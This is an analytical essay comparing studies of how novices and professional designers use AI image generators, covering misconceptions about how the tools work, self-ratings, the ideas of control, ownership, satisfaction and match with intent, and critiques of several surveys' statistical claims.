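Before trying the tasks, 10 of the 17 artists and hobbyists in the Canadian study agreed that they understood how image generators work internally. Many of the 17 then explained this incorrectly. Five thought the AI searches for pictures online and combines them, and five others thought it retrieves results from an existing collection.

These beliefs help explain why some participants blamed their own wording when an image came out wrong. Someone who thinks of the generator as a search engine will expect the right words to lead to the right picture, when the same prompt might have worked on a second try.

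The participants did four tasks of up to seven minutes each, some with a picture to reproduce, and rated themselves after each one. These ratings did not reliably match the results. One man's first few images lacked the cat, the main subject of the task, but he reported no confusion. He admitted some only when the interviewer mentioned that the cat was missing. Another man rated himself confident after producing an image that wasn't close to the one he was given. The researchers suggest that people may want to appear competent in front of an observer.

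Half of the tasks came with a short comic-style tutorial on how generators work. Satisfaction averaged 3.91 out of 5 with the tutorial and 3.36 without, though the researchers didn't treat these ratings as a measure of performance. The difference may reflect better images, but it may also reflect lower expectations. One participant who had learned that the model favours some words over others said that the outputs no longer surprised her much. Four participants were reluctant to use the tutorial because they thought it might limit their creativity.

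### Control, ownership, satisfaction and match

Reports on creative work with AI often treat four separate things as one:

| | What it means for the organiser |
|---|---|
| Control | She can change the parts she wants to change |
| Ownership | The poster feels like hers |
| Satisfaction | She is pleased with it |
| Match with intent | It shows what she meant, either at the start or now |

She could have a close match, control or ownership without the others. If the first image happened to show exactly the lawn she had pictured, the match would be perfect, but she would have had almost no control over it. She would have full control and ownership of a picture she drew entirely herself, but if she drew it badly, it would be a poor match.

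Anthropic's interviews are mainly about control. The Decoder reports that all 125 creative professionals wanted to keep control of their work, and that many (it gives no number) admitted AI ended up making creative decisions. Both can be true, depending on which decisions the AI makes and whether the person can reverse them. An illustrator who lets the model choose the pattern on a blanket still has control if she can overrule it, but she has lost some if the model keeps choosing the expression on the main character's face and she can't get it changed. To tell these cases apart, an interviewer would need to ask which decisions the person cared about and whether they had tried to reverse any.

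Students in the Milan survey answered separate questions about ownership and creativity. In the English version, 31.3% agreed that they had less ownership of their projects since they started using AI, and 31.1% agreed that they were less creative. Broadbent combines these as 31% who reported a loss of "ownership or creative agency". But the two groups may not be the same people, so between 31% and about 62% of students could have agreed with at least one statement. Neither question covered whether students could control the output or whether it matched their ideas.

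Broadbent also writes that heavy use of AI "does not affect the perception of project ownership or creativity". Nearly a third of students reported a loss of each, so this claim is too strong, although more students disagreed than agreed that they had felt a loss. Students also used AI mainly for work other than design, such as finding and summarising sources, brainstorming and correcting their writing. Only 32% had used it to generate images, diagrams or technical drawings for design work. Making prototypes, which 12% had done with AI, was the only activity linked to feelings of loss. With so many activities tested, that link could be a coincidence, but it makes sense that people feel a loss most when AI does the part they think of as design.

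About 86% of the students said they edited AI output most of the time or always. Editing may help them keep a sense of ownership, though the survey can't show whether it does. In journals kept for a research course, students said they used AI heavily to find and summarise sources but more often developed the argument themselves. Although the content didn't count towards their marks, the journals were compulsory, so students may have described what they thought their lecturer would approve of.

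People can also claim a work publicly without feeling that it is theirs. *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition* (2025) describes an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which writers regard AI-generated text as belonging to the AI but don't disclose its role. In the Proactive Co-Creator trial, by contrast, participants rated their willingness to claim credit lower than their sense of ownership.

The Venice study asked designers separately about their satisfaction with AI results and how well AI matched what they had in mind. Before the task, they rated their satisfaction with the results they usually got from AI at an average of 3.69 out of 5. Afterwards, they rated their satisfaction with their blender concepts at 2.73. Their agreement that AI produced content in line with the brief they had in mind hardly changed, from 3.31 to 3.27. Satisfaction may have fallen because an hour was too short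 to produce three finished views of a new product, rather than because the AI understood the designers less well than usual. The question about satisfaction also changed between the two questionnaires, and the combined score for that group of questions showed no significant change.

Designers who used AI mainly to test their ideas were more satisfied with the results than those who also generated images with it (3.2 compared with 2.3), but the second group's concepts scored 1.1 points higher for aesthetic quality. People may be happier with a plainer result they worked out themselves. Heavy AI users in the essay trial were also satisfied with essays that didn't sound like them, so in both cases satisfaction didn't match something else that people care about. But the groups of designers had only five and ten members, who chose their own way of working, so the difference may be due to chance.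 *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, reports a similar pattern on a much larger scale: users rate conversations in which they seek advice higher than those in which they ask for a finished task.

Cavallin and Spagnol also report that the designers who mainly tested ideas scored 0.7 points higher on meeting the requirements. But if the individual scores they list are correct, the advantage can be at most 0.2 points, given who was in each group. Thirteen of the 16 designers got the full 5 points, and the others got 3 or 4. So the study offers little support for its conclusion that generating images makes designers less faithful to a brief. In any case, the judges compared each blender with the researchers' brief, not with what the designer had pictured.

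### Where novices and professionals differ

People with and without design skills differ most clearly in what they can do when the generator fails. One interviewee in the Canadian study, who makes posters for his coffee shop with AI, called his method "all try and fail" but still preferred it to hiring someone. A professional designer can stop prompting and draw the missing part, or fix it in Photoshop. One of the Venice designers had ChatGPT write prompts for Midjourney, and the highest scorer combined four tools. For people with these skills, a failed prompt takes up some time but doesn't determine how the final work looks.

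Professionals also seem to have more specific needs. The blender task required the same object from three angles, and several designers couldn't get the generator to keep it consistent, a problem that a hobbyist who needs one picture wouldn't have. According to The Decoder, designers were an exception among the creative professionals Anthropic studied because they were more frustrated than satisfied. This fits Chiang's argument that text prompts serve people worst when they care about small details. Image editors have improved since then, so some of the consistency problems may be gone.

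The two groups are alike in other ways. A designer in the Venice study explained AI's failures by saying that "we're not able to ask correctly". The Canadian researchers found the same self-blame among people learning the tools. Years of design work didn't predict better results with AI either. The highest scorer had one to three years of design experience and more than two years with AI tools, and designers with at least 18 months of AI experience got stuck less often on average. With 16 people, this is only a hint that AI experience helps, and frequent AI users did slightly worse than others in the much larger recreation experiment.

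No study here gave novices and professionals the same task. The Canadian participants had seven minutes and, for some tasks, a picture to copy, while the Venice designers had an hour and an open brief. The Canadian participants also weren't complete beginners, since 14 of the 17 had used image generators before and 11 were visual artists. A fairer comparison would have novices and professionals sketch their own ideas for the same poster, make them with the same tool, and then say which departures from the sketch they had chosen and which they had only tolerated.
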